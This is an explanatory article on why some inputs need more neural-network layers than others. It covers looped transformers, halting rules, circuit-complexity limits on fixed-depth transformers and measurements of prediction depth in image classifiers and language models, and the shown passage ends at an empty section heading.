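# Why some inputs need more layers than others: input-dependent computation depth in neural networks

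## What does it mean for an input to need more layers?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of stages called layers. Its depth is the number of layer applications an input passes through in sequence. In most networks the designer fixes the depth before training, so a sharp photograph of a cat goes through as many layers as a blurred photograph that could show an otter or a beaver. In a network with input-dependent computation depth, the number of layers applied varies from one input to the next.

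In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) trained networks to set their own number of steps, and much of the modern work starts from this paper. Graves observed that the time it takes to state a problem has little to do with how much thought it takes to solve it. Fermat could write his conjecture in a margin, but the proof took three and a half centuries. Researchers have since built image classifiers and language models that stop early on some inputs and run longer on others. Whether this helps depends on how much inputs differ in the depth they need, and "need" has several meanings here that are easy to confuse.

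### What a layer does

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then alters these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can take on something from the noun that "it" stands for. A small network called an MLP then works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If x₀ is the token's original vector and fₗ is the computation in layer l, then

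xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + fₗ(xₗ₋₁).

After the last layer, an output step converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Some newer designs replace the single stream with several parallel ones, as *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) does for a model that repeats its layers, but the layers still add to a shared state.

Because every layer adds to the same vector, an experimenter can apply the output step early, for example after layer 3, to get an intermediate prediction. The usefulness of these predictions varies from model to model. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) found that the scores from most intermediate layers of the language model Qwen2-7B bore little resemblance to the final scores, or even tended in the opposite direction.

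Much of the work within a layer happens in parallel. Attention heads run side by side, and the layer processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so a graphics processor can spread the arithmetic over thousands of units. The layers themselves must run in sequence, because fₗ takes xₗ₋₁ as its input, which the previous layer must finish computing first. With enough processors, doubling a layer's width adds little time, while doubling the number of layers takes about twice as long. A count of FLOPs, the arithmetic operations in a computation, does not reflect this difference.

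Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers without MLPs, and their results show what a second layer can add. A model with no layers can only predict the next token from the present one, which is enough to follow "Barack" with "Obama". One attention layer lets the model look back at an earlier token and adjust its prediction. Only in models with at least two attention layers did they find what they call induction heads. Suppose a story has mentioned a man named Tarn Velloy, a name absent from the training data, and the text has just reached "Tarn" again. A head in the first layer has already marked each token's vector with the identity of the token before it. A head in the second layer searches for a vector marked "Tarn", finds it at "Velloy", and raises the probability of that name. The first layer cannot do this search because the marks are not there yet.

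"Barack" and "Tarn" need different depths, but a standard two-layer model runs both layers on each. GPT-3 runs all 96 of its layers on every input. Fixed depth is practical because training fits each layer to the output of the layer before it, and because it keeps inputs at the same layer when a computer processes many together. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, call fixed depth convenient for training but wasteful when the model is in use. A language model also repeats the whole pass for every token it generates. Writing out its reasoning first gives it more sequential steps before the answer, but each token of that reasoning, however predictable, still goes through every layer.

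### Looped networks

In an ordinary stack, more depth means more layers, each with its own parameters (the numbers that training sets). A looped network instead applies one block of layers repeatedly. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic step as

hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ),

where hᵣ is the state after r loops and F is the same block every time. If the block has L layers and runs R times, the input passes through R × L layer applications, while the model stores the parameters of only L layers. R is then a setting that a user can change after training, or that the network itself can vary from one input to another.

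Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a block of four layers. Le and colleagues report that the same trained model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, is 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32. These loop counts correspond to 32, 64 and 128 layer applications in the block, and the last doubling adds half a percentage point. Because these are averages over a whole test, they don't show whether the extra loops helped nearly every question a little or a few questions a lot. Variable depth is most useful in the second case.

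A loop adds no parameters but requires as much arithmetic as the same number of distinct layers. Two networks of equal depth can still be good at different tasks if one loops its layers and the other doesn't. In one comparison that Le and colleagues describe, a 12-layer block run twice scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, while 24 distinct layers trained on the same data scored 29.3%. The looped model was worse at plain text prediction.

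### Four quantities that come apart

The *required depth* of a problem is the fewest sequential layers with which any network of a given kind and size could solve it. The definition fixes kind and size because width can substitute for depth. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) point out that a shallower network can often do the work of a deeper one if it is exponentially wider, but that much width is impractical. They use Sudoku as an example. In an easy puzzle many blanks can be filled independently, whereas in a hard one each blank depends on others, so extra processors are little help.

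Required depth is also a property of a class of problems rather than of a single input. For any one Sudoku, a trivial network can store the solution in its weights and output it immediately. A particular puzzle needs many layers in the sense that it belongs to a class, such as puzzles with long chains of dependent steps, that no shallow network of reasonable size solves in general. Even for a class, the required depth may be hard to determine. Graves noted that finding the minimum number of steps in full generality would amount to solving the halting problem, which no program can do.

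*Prediction depth* is the layer after which a particular trained network's prediction for an input no longer changes. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced it for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose internal vectors were nearest to the input image's vector, and let those 30 vote on the class. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the vote matches the network's final answer at every layer through to the end, whether or not that answer is correct. It doesn't establish how many layers a problem needs, because a network can settle early on a lucky guess or take twenty layers to do something another network would do in two.

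*Exit depth* is the depth at which a variable-depth network actually stops. Many looped models have a halting gate, a small trained unit that outputs a probability of stopping after each loop. Under the usual rule, given in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026), the network exits at the first loop t for which q₁ + … + qₜ reaches a threshold α, where qₛ is the probability of stopping exactly at loop s. The exit loop can be far from the average stopping point implied by these probabilities. In an example from *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (Wu, Heo and Tan, 2026), a token's average stopping point is 3.7 loops out of eight, but the gate assigns 18% of the probability to the eighth loop. The sum is therefore only 82% after seven loops, so with a threshold of 90% the token runs all eight.

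Exit depth can also be much greater than prediction depth. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) cites a study of eight looped models by Olszowiec and colleagues. In most of these models, the top prediction for the large majority of generated tokens was already final after the first loop. In Ouro, a family of looped language models with a trained exit gate, the gate fired several loops after the top prediction had become final.

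*Oracle depth* is the earliest exit that gives an acceptable answer, identified in hindsight using every layer's prediction. It can be used to evaluate stopping rules but not as a stopping rule itself, because it uses the true answer to pick the loop, as *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes of its own version. Definitions of "acceptable" also differ. The oracle of Wei and colleagues requires similarity to the final layer, whether or not the final layer is right, while others require the correct answer.

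On MathQA, a set of mathematical questions, Wang and colleagues' looped model scored 54.7% at its best fixed depth, 56.9% with a trained gate, and 61.0% with an oracle that chose a depth giving the correct answer wherever one existed. No depth gave a correct answer for the remaining 39% of questions, so a better stopping rule would not have helped with them. The 61% is probably inflated, because a model whose choice changes from loop to loop will sometimes land on the right option by chance, and the oracle score counts that as a success.

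### A worked example

Take a six-layer image classifier and three photographs, of a cat, a wolf and an otter, with these intermediate predictions:

| Photograph | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| Wolf | dog | fox | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Otter | seal | beaver | mink | seal | beaver | otter |

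The prediction depths are 1, 3 and 6. All three final answers are correct and none appears at an earlier layer, so the oracle depths are the same. Perfect stopping would use an average of (1 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 3.33 layers instead of 6, which saves 44%. The skip ratio that Wei and colleagues use, (L − l) / L for an exit at layer l of L, is 5/6, 1/2 and 0 for the three inputs, which also averages to 0.44.

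A real stopping rule can't use the table's answers from later layers, so when "cat" appears at layer 1, the rule has no way to check that it will still be the answer at layer 6. A simple rule is to stop when two layers in a row agree. This gives exits at layers 2, 4 and 6, an average of 4 and a saving of 33%. All the answers are still correct, but partly by luck. If the otter had come out as "seal" at both of the first two layers, the rule would have stopped there with the wrong animal. Stopping every photograph at layer 3 uses fewer layers on average than perfect stopping, but it gets the otter wrong.

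If one entry changed so that layer 2 gave "otter" for the third photograph but layer 3 was wrong again, the prediction depth would still be 6, but the oracle depth would fall to 2, and the average for perfect stopping would drop from 3.33 layers to 2. Whenever the final answer is correct, a correctness oracle stops no later than the prediction depth, and it may stop much earlier. If the final answer is wrong, either no layer was correct and there is no oracle depth, or an earlier layer was correct and later layers replaced its answer with a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking.

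### Two kinds of hard input

Suppose a text says that Ann is Ben's mother, Ben is Cara's father, and Cara is Dev's mother. It follows that Ann is Dev's great-grandmother, but working this out requires combining the three links. A longer chain requires more combining, which extra layers can do. Popescu and colleagues varied this kind of difficulty by using arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations.

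No amount of computation can determine the next word after "My name is" at the start of a text by an unknown author. The best a model can do is give each name a probability in proportion to how common it is, and more layers can't improve on that. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) separate this kind of uncertainty from missing knowledge with two prompts about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one continuation, so any uncertainty about it reflects missing knowledge. "Vänern is" has many, so a model would remain uncertain even if it were infinitely large and had infinite training data.

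The two kinds of difficulty can look alike inside the network, since both produce uncertain predictions. A rule that continues until the model is confident will run "My name is" through every layer without improving its prediction. Graves saw something close to this in 2016 on ordinary text. His network took more steps where the next character was hard to predict, such as at the spaces between words, and its predictions did not improve by much. Prediction depth has a similar weakness. When several names are almost tied, a tiny change in the scores puts a different one on top, so the top prediction may keep changing long after the probabilities have effectively settled. Wei and colleagues observed such a pattern in GPT-OSS-20B, where the overall scores were stable from early on while the ranking among close candidates kept shifting.

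A better criterion is whether more depth would improve the answer. Wang and colleagues trained their gate directly on this criterion. For each training example, they computed the loss, a measure of prediction error, at several depths, and labelled a loop "continue" only if some deeper loop lowered the loss by more than a set margin. Under this rule, the model should keep looping on the family puzzle but stop on "My name is" as soon as its probabilities are about right.

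A token can be knowable and still be out of a model's reach however many layers it uses. Ahdritz and colleagues compared a small model with a larger one and counted the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge where the larger model was confident. Simple classifiers that read only the small model's internal vectors could predict which tokens these were, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is encouraging for efforts to use a network's internal vectors to decide when to stop computing. But the larger models in such pairs have more parameters as well as more layers, and much of what they add is stored facts, such as dates, people and technical terms. If a looped model's weights don't contain the location of Vänern, running more loops will not supply it.

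## Why do some problems require more sequential steps than others?

A longer chain of family relations takes more combining, but the number of sequential steps can grow much more slowly than the chain. Take nine people, each the parent of the next, so that eight relations connect the first to the last. Working from one end takes seven steps, with parent and parent making grandparent, then grandparent and parent making great-grandparent, and so on. Combining neighbouring links in pairs takes only three rounds. The first round turns eight parent links into four grandparent links, the second turns these into two links of four generations each, and the third joins the two. This still requires seven combinations (4 + 2 + 1), but those within a round don't depend on one another, so they can be done at the same time.

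Combining a chain of n relations takes n − 1 steps if they are combined one at a time, but only log₂ n rounds (rounded up) if neighboring pairs are combined at the same time. A chain of a thousand relations takes 999 steps the first way and 10 rounds the second. Since a transformer layer works on all tokens at once, a fixed number of layers can carry out a whole round.

Pairing works here because grouping doesn't affect the result (the operation is associative) and because the summary of a long stretch is about as small as the summary of a short one. For example, "ancestor eight generations back" takes hardly more room than "parent". The steps of an arbitrary computer program can't be summarised this compactly. Summarising steps 501 to 1,000 before the first 500 have finished would require allowing for every state the memory might be in after step 500, and a memory of just 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰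 states.

The same doubling works on a network of connections. Suppose a table lists the direct flights among n cities, and the question is whether a traveller can get from one city to another with any number of changes. Each round marks cities i and j as connected if the table already connects i to some city k and k to j. After r rounds the table contains every pair within 2ʳ flights of each other, so it takes three rounds to connect two cities that are eight flights apart. The method needs so few rounds only because each one checks n³ combinations of i, k and j, which is a million for 100 cities.

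### What fixed depth rules out

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that compute with zeros and ones. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, whatever the input length, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. These circuits are good at counting because they may use threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1.

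Transformers with a fixed number of layers fall into TC⁰ if they store their numbers to about log n bits for an input of n tokens. Each layer then consists of sums, products and comparisons that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can carry out, and a stack of 32 or 80 such layers still has a fixed depth. For any problem outside TC⁰, every such transformer therefore fails on some sufficiently long input, regardless of its training.

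Some problems that look sequential are in TC⁰. For example, if each instruction in a list either flips a light or leaves it alone, the light's final state depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a circuit can count all the flips at once. If the instructions instead rearrange five cups in a row, their order matters, so counting isn't enough. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve at a depth proportional to log n. With four cups, the problem is back in TC⁰, even though order still matters.

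Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Complexity theorists generally believe, but have not proved, that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can follow five cups through arbitrarily many moves. The same conjecture implies the limit on the flight problem, which computer scientists call reachability or graph connectivity. Reachability is among the hardest problems in NL, a class that contains all of NC¹, so if reachability were in TC⁰, all of NC¹ would be too.

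As of December 2026, the conjecture TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ appears to be still open, though the evidence for this is partly indirect. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, listed it as unproved when last checked on August 10, 2026. That autumn AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory, but none that decides this one. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. The limits above don't assume that hypothesis. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports a proof that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, but this doesn't separate any of the classes above. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance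 Fortnow judged in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

A conjecture can support many theorems and still be false, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the autumn showed. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the refutation lowered his confidence even in P ≠ NP, from 97% to 95%, and that the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%.

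### How much depth is enough

The limits above apply when depth stays fixed as inputs grow. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that very slow growth in depth is enough to overcome these limits. Their first theorem covers regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise while reading from left to right. The cup game is an example, with one state for each arrangement of the cups. For any regular language, they constructed a looped transformer that repeats a block of eight layers, then applies nine final layers. For strings of length n, it runs the block log₂ n times, rounded up, using the same weights for every length.

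Part of the block's work is to calculate which tokens to combine in the current round. A network with distinct layers can have this information built into each layer, which reduces the total to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The second theorem shows that a network can solve reachability among n points with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, using the doubling method.

Read the other way round, the formulas give the input size that a fixed depth can cover. With 32 layers, as in the language model OLMo 7B, a transformer can recognise any regular language up to 64 tokens and solve reachability for up to 128 points. With 80 layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, the limits are 262,144 tokens and 2.1 billion points. (Merrill and Sabharwal's own figures for regular languages, 107 and 440,000 tokens, leave out the rounding.)

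The construction behind the reachability figures uses n³ blank padding tokens as working space, which is about two million tokens for 128 points and around 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. At the larger size, the padding would make the problem impractical to solve, not the depth. The figures also describe networks with weights set by hand for a single task, so they don't show that OLMo or Llama has learned either algorithm.

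To find out what training achieves, Merrill and Sabharwal gave ordinary, unlooped transformers the cup game in a version with 60 possible rearrangements. They trained on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 moves and recorded the last position at which a model was still at least 95% accurate. Across depths from 6 to 24 layers, the best model at each depth followed the line

depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

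Each doubling of the sequence therefore required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theoretical construction with distinct layers. On this line, 6 layers are enough for about 23 moves and 24 layers for about 310.

Increasing width helped far less than increasing depth. At six layers, widening the model from 128 to 1,024 numbers per token extended the reliable range only from about 9 moves to about 30. If the fitted trend continued, a six-layer model would need a width of several hundred trillion to match the 24-layer one. That trend was fitted to only four widths, so the figure illustrates the shape of the curve and is not a forecast. Parameter count can't explain why depth helped more, because making a model eight times wider adds many more parameters than making it four times deeper.

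### Width and written reasoning as substitutes

Theory predicts the poor return on width. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC⁰ even if its width grows as any polynomial in the input length. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*. They prove that two layers can distinguish one ring of n points from two rings of n/2 points, a connectivity problem, if the width grows only in proportion to n. With a slightly larger width, a similar method handles connectivity in general with high probability.

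The results differ because the two papers define a layer differently. In the construction by Yehudai and colleagues, attention gathers a description of the whole graph into one token, and the MLP then solves the problem there. They allow the MLP to compute any function of a token's vector, whereas the MLP in Merrill and Sabharwal's model is a small network of fixed depth. If connectivity is outside TC⁰, an MLP that solves it must have more internal layers as the graph grows. Those internal layers do the sequential work, but the layer count doesn't include them.

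The trade can still be worthwhile for small graphs, where a wide vector easily holds the whole graph. In experiments with a fixed number of parameters, Yehudai and colleagues found tasks on which shallow, wide models were as accurate as deep, narrow ones and ran much faster. They also found a task on which a few extra layers can't make up for vectors that are much too narrow. If each token lists one point's outgoing links, and the model must check whether any two points link to each other, the product of its width, precision, number of heads and number of layers must grow at least in proportion to n. This bound doesn't depend on any conjecture.

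Chain of thought, a language model's written reasoning, also adds sequential steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC⁰ if it writes a number of steps proportional to log n, but can follow the cups if it runs that many extra loops instead. A longer chain of thought, such as one token per move, also works but is slow. For 1,024 moves, the looped construction needs 8 × 10 + 9 = 89 layer applications in sequence, while a 32-layer model that writes a token for every move needs 32 × 1,024 = 32,768.

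Looping isn't known to be better for every kind of problem, though. Unless the classes NC and P are equal, which is another open question, a transformer with logarithmic depth can't solve some problems that an ordinary computer solves efficiently. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include computing the output of an arbitrary Boolean circuit. The pairing trick fails for these problems, and a long chain of thought has an advantage over a few dozen loops.

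### Following pointers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, built a task that chains k of the lookups an induction head performs, with k adjusting the difficulty. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so "b" is the answer for one hop. The second hop goes from that "b" to the "b" before it, which is followed by "c", so "c" is the answer for two hops.

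Following k hops can take fewer than k sequential steps, even though each hop starts where the last one ended, because every position in the string can find the end of its own first hop at the same time. If position 12 leads to position 7, and 7 leads to 5, then one more lookup gives position 12 its two-hop destination. Each further lookup doubles the number of hops, to four and then eight. Sanford and colleagues built a transformer that follows k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down), which is six layers for 16 hops.

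Trained models behaved similarly. Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of 100 letters with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to four hops, five for up to eight, and six for up to 16. The models' attention patterns closely matched the intermediate destinations in the hand-built solution, which is better evidence than accuracy alone that the models had learned the doubling method.

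A recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and carries a limited memory forward, needs at least k layers for this task unless its memory is very large, so the required depth depends heavily on the kind of network. The proof that transformers can't do much better than log k layers is less secure. It assumes that a group of computers, each with room for only part of a graph, needs a number of communication rounds proportional to log n to tell one ring from two. Yehudai and colleagues still treated this as a conjecture in 2025, and their two-layer solution avoids it by giving one token enough room for the entire ring.

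### When one finding changes the next question

In the examples so far, a later step needs an earlier result as its input. Depth can also help because an earlier result shows what is worth looking for next. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, studied this in a setting where a model has to infer a hidden rule from examples in its prompt. Each example is a pair (x, y) with

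y = θ · x + noise,

where θ is a list of numbers that differs from prompt to prompt. The model must estimate θ well enough to predict y for a new x. A layer can gather only a few summary numbers, or measurements, from the examples. Raj and Reddy fixed the total number of measurements and compared a model that takes them all in one layer with a model that spreads them over many.

If θ comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the model gains nothing by taking measurements in sequence rather than all at once. The uncertainty left after a measurement depends on what the model measured, not on the value it found, so the best set of measurements is the same whatever the results.

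Raj and Reddy then drew θ from a tree with eight levels of branching, which has 255 branching points and 256 end points. Each end point is one possible θ. A measurement at the first branching point shows whether θ lies to the left or to the right, and so which of the two branching points below to measure next. Eight measurements are enough to follow a single path to the end. A one-layer model's measurements are set before the path is known. It can blend all the branching points at one level into a single measurement, but the relevant signal weakens with each level until it is lost in the noise. At the noise level in their calculation, blending can resolve roughly the first three levels, while following the path can resolve nearly six.

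The trained models broadly agreed with the theory. On Gaussian data, a one-layer model and a model with one measurement per layer had about the same error. On the tree, the deep model did better than the best one-layer strategy that Raj and Reddy could compute, but worse than the path-following strategy. Raj and Reddy also recorded the settings that determined the deep model's measurements on one prompt and inserted them while the model processed another. The error rose sharply when the two prompts belonged to distant parts of the tree and the swap began in an early layer, but barely changed when the prompts were close together in the tree or the swap began in a late layer. This is direct evidence that the measurements in later layers depend on the results of earlier ones.

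The rule that depth helps only when a result changes the next measurement holds within this framework, which limits how much information tokens can exchange and uses a simplified form of attention. Raj and Reddy cite work by Bordelon and colleagues in which depth helps instead because the way inputs vary differs from prompt to prompt, and each layer performs another step of gradual numerical improvement. The tree result also applies more to a family of prompts than to single prompts, because all 256 end points lie at the same distance from the top and no prompt has a shorter path than another.

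### Inputs of the same length

The logarithmic theorems relate depth to input length in the worst case. Two inputs of equal length can need very different depths. Suppose the cup game also has an instruction that puts the cups back in their starting order. Only the moves after the last such instruction matter, so a list of 1,000 instructions may require combining only the final four. In Sanford and colleagues' task, every string was 100 letters long, but one hop needed two layers and 16 hops needed six.

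In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the number of layers needed to determine connectivity depends on the distance between connected points rather than on input length. They proved that a simplified transformer with non-negative weights and L layers can handle every graph in which connected points are at most 3ᴸ links apart, but not every graph with distances of 3ᴸ + 1. The reach triples with each layer. If every point already has a record of the points within distance r, attention can match two points up to 2r apart, because their records overlap, and copy one point's record to the other, which adds another r for a total of 3r. A line of 81 points therefore needs four layers because its ends are 80 links apart, while a star of 81 points needs only one because its points are at most two links apart.

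A short input can still be hard. A 32-layer network can cover 64 tokens for regular languages, but a program only a few lines long can run for a million steps.

The theorems also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate lines of ten points. The longest distance in those lines is nine links, the most that two layers can handle in theory. The models had learned the shortcut of calling two points connected if both had many links. Neither other training settings nor more layers fixed this.

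Ye and colleagues trace the shortcut to training graphs with distances longer than the model's depth can handle. The correct algorithm can't produce the right answer on these graphs, so training reinforces the shortcut instead. When they removed those graphs from the training data, a standard two-layer transformer learned to handle the separate lines. A few graphs beyond the limit did little harm in the simplified model, but models trained without the graphs exactly at the limit, only on shorter distances, failed to generalise to longer ones within the limit.

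## Do trained networks settle easy inputs in earlier layers?

Ordinary training scores only a network's final answer, so it doesn't reward settling on that answer in an earlier layer. Any tendency to settle easy inputs earlier is therefore a by-product. There is good evidence of this tendency in image classifiers. In language models, common words settle early, but researchers disagree about whether harder problems make a model use more of its layers.

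### Image classifiers

Baldock and colleagues find prediction depth from a vote among 30 similar training images at each layer. Suppose a network with five hidden layers classifies a photograph of a frog, and the votes come out like this:

| | Pixels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning class (votes) | deer (12) | frog (14) | frog (13) | cat (11) | frog (16) | frog (24) | frog (30) |
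| Votes for frog | 9 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 30 |

The network's answer is "frog", and the vote matches it at every stage from layer 4 onwards, so the prediction depth is 4. "Frog" also won at layers 1 and 2, but those wins don't count because "cat" won at layer 3. The margin at layer 3 was a single vote, so if one of the cats among the 30 neighbours had been a frog, the prediction depth would have been 1.

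Averaging over many networks reduces the effect of such accidents. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three designs and four datasets. Each network was trained on a random 90% of the training images, so every image was sometimes in the training set and sometimes held out. The designs were ResNet18 and VGG16, which are convolutional networks that scan an image with small filters, and a plain MLP with seven hidden layers. The datasets were Fashion MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR100 (small photographs in a hundred classes).

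Clear, typical images had lower prediction depths than confusing or mislabelled ones. In ResNet18, the average depth was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which is roughly how a person would rank the tasks by difficulty. For most Fashion MNIST images, a vote based on the raw pixels gave the same answer as the full network.

Networks of the same design settled largely the same images in later layers, even when their random starting weights differed. ResNet18 and VGG16 matched each other more closely than VGG16 matched the MLP, probably because the first two are both convolutional. The layer at which an image settles therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the kind of network.

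Prediction depth also depends on the probe, the tool used to read a prediction from a layer. Baldock and colleagues tried logistic regression, which separates classes using weighted sums of a layer's numbers. It could separate the entire CIFAR10 training set after VGG16's first convolution. A prediction depth based on that probe would have put nearly every training image at the first layer, even the confusing ones.

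### What early settling predicts

Predictions that settle early are more likely to be correct and are more reproducible. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 ResNet18 networks on each full training set, changing only the random seed. They took the prediction depths of test images from one network and measured how well the other 24 agreed with one another. The other 24 mostly gave the same answer for images that settled early in the one network, and often disagreed on images that settled late.

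Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. Some images settle early on the wrong class in many networks, and a stopping rule based on early agreement would accept all of these wrong answers.

Images with low prediction depths are also generally learned sooner. Baldock and colleagues found this by recording the training step after which the network's answer for each image stopped changing. They also gave 40% of the CIFAR10 training images random labels. Early in training, VGG16 assigned a mislabelled image to its original class, and it learned the false label only later. In the trained network, early layers likewise grouped the image with its original class, and late layers grouped it with its false label. Late settling can thus mean that the network has memorised an exception rather than needed more layers for a hard image.

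Training can also change the depth at which the same images settle. VGG16 normally has a wide margin between its top two scores for images with low prediction depths (the correlation between depth and the logarithm of the margin is −0.70). Baldock and colleagues trained it to tell horses from deer with very small training steps and a loss that no longer changes the weights once an answer is right. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the training images separated into classes only in the last layers. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

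### Three kinds of difficult image

An image can have one prediction depth when the network has trained on it and another when it hasn't. Baldock and colleagues use the two depths to separate easy images from three kinds of difficult ones, which they illustrate with the birds in CIFAR10:

| Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Kind of image | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
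| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds flying against a blue background, which resemble aeroplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

The network would settle early on "aeroplane" for a new photograph of a bird against a blue sky, and the remaining layers wouldn't correct it. For ostriches, later layers make the answer worse. On the 100 images that best fitted this third kind, ResNet18's final answer was right 25% of the time, compared with 98% for the vote at layer 4.

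That gain has limited practical use because Baldock and colleagues picked the 100 images using each one's depth in networks that had trained on it with its correct label, and this depth isn't available for a new photograph. The selection also favours the result, since a low depth in training generally means that the image's neighbours in early layers already vote for the correct class.

Images that are hard for a network may be easy for people. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, compared VGG16's prediction depths on the 10,000 CIFAR10 test images with the labels about 50 people gave each image. Some images that people found easy settled late, often because they contained text or a cluttered background. In a few photographs of aeroplanes, the network seems to have mistaken the vapour trail for a bird's neck or leg. Other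 images puzzled people but settled early because the training set contained a very similar picture. The network also settled very early on "ship" for a truck photographed without its cab.

### Reading predictions inside a language model

A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so researchers usually read its layers with its own output step instead of a vote among neighbours. Since the residual stream is a running total, the final scores after L layers can be written from any layer l as

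scores = W · norm(xₗ + fₗ₊₁ + … + f_L),

where norm rescales the vector and the matrix W turns it into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* leaves out the later layers' additions and computes W · norm(xₗ).

This works well for some models and badly for others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it produced no sensible predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction at more than half of the layers was often just the last token the model had read. One cause is that different layers can represent the same information differently, while W fits only the form used at the final layer.

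Belrose and colleagues' *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

W · norm(Aₗxₗ + bₗ).

Training adjusts only the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ, leaving the model fixed, to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's own final probabilities. Using those probabilities as the target, instead of the true next token, makes the lens less likely to learn facts that the model doesn't contain. To check that the lens relies on features the model uses, the researchers erased one direction at a time from the vectors at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The directions whose removal changed the lens's output most also tended to change the model's output most (a rank correlation of 0.89).

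A lens makes it possible to measure prediction depth in language models. Belrose and colleagues did this for Pythia 12B on multiple-choice questions and compared the depth with how long the model had taken to learn each answer, using 143 copies saved during training. Depth and learning time were positively correlated on all 11 tests they reported, from 0.16 on a test of logical entailment to 0.66 on one of physical common sense. When they used the logit lens instead, two of the correlations were negative, so the choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Answers can settle early or late even when they are no more accurate than guesses. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning with four options per question, the model got only 21% right, but the correlation was still 0.50.

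Both lenses show what an observer can read from a layer, while *causal patching* tests how the model uses that information. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies the vector at one token and one layer from the first run into the second, and then runs the remaining layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, copied vectors from a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative into a prompt with a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D when the vector was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a late layer. The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the valid options at the top, which supports the tuned lens result.

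### Common words and first tokens

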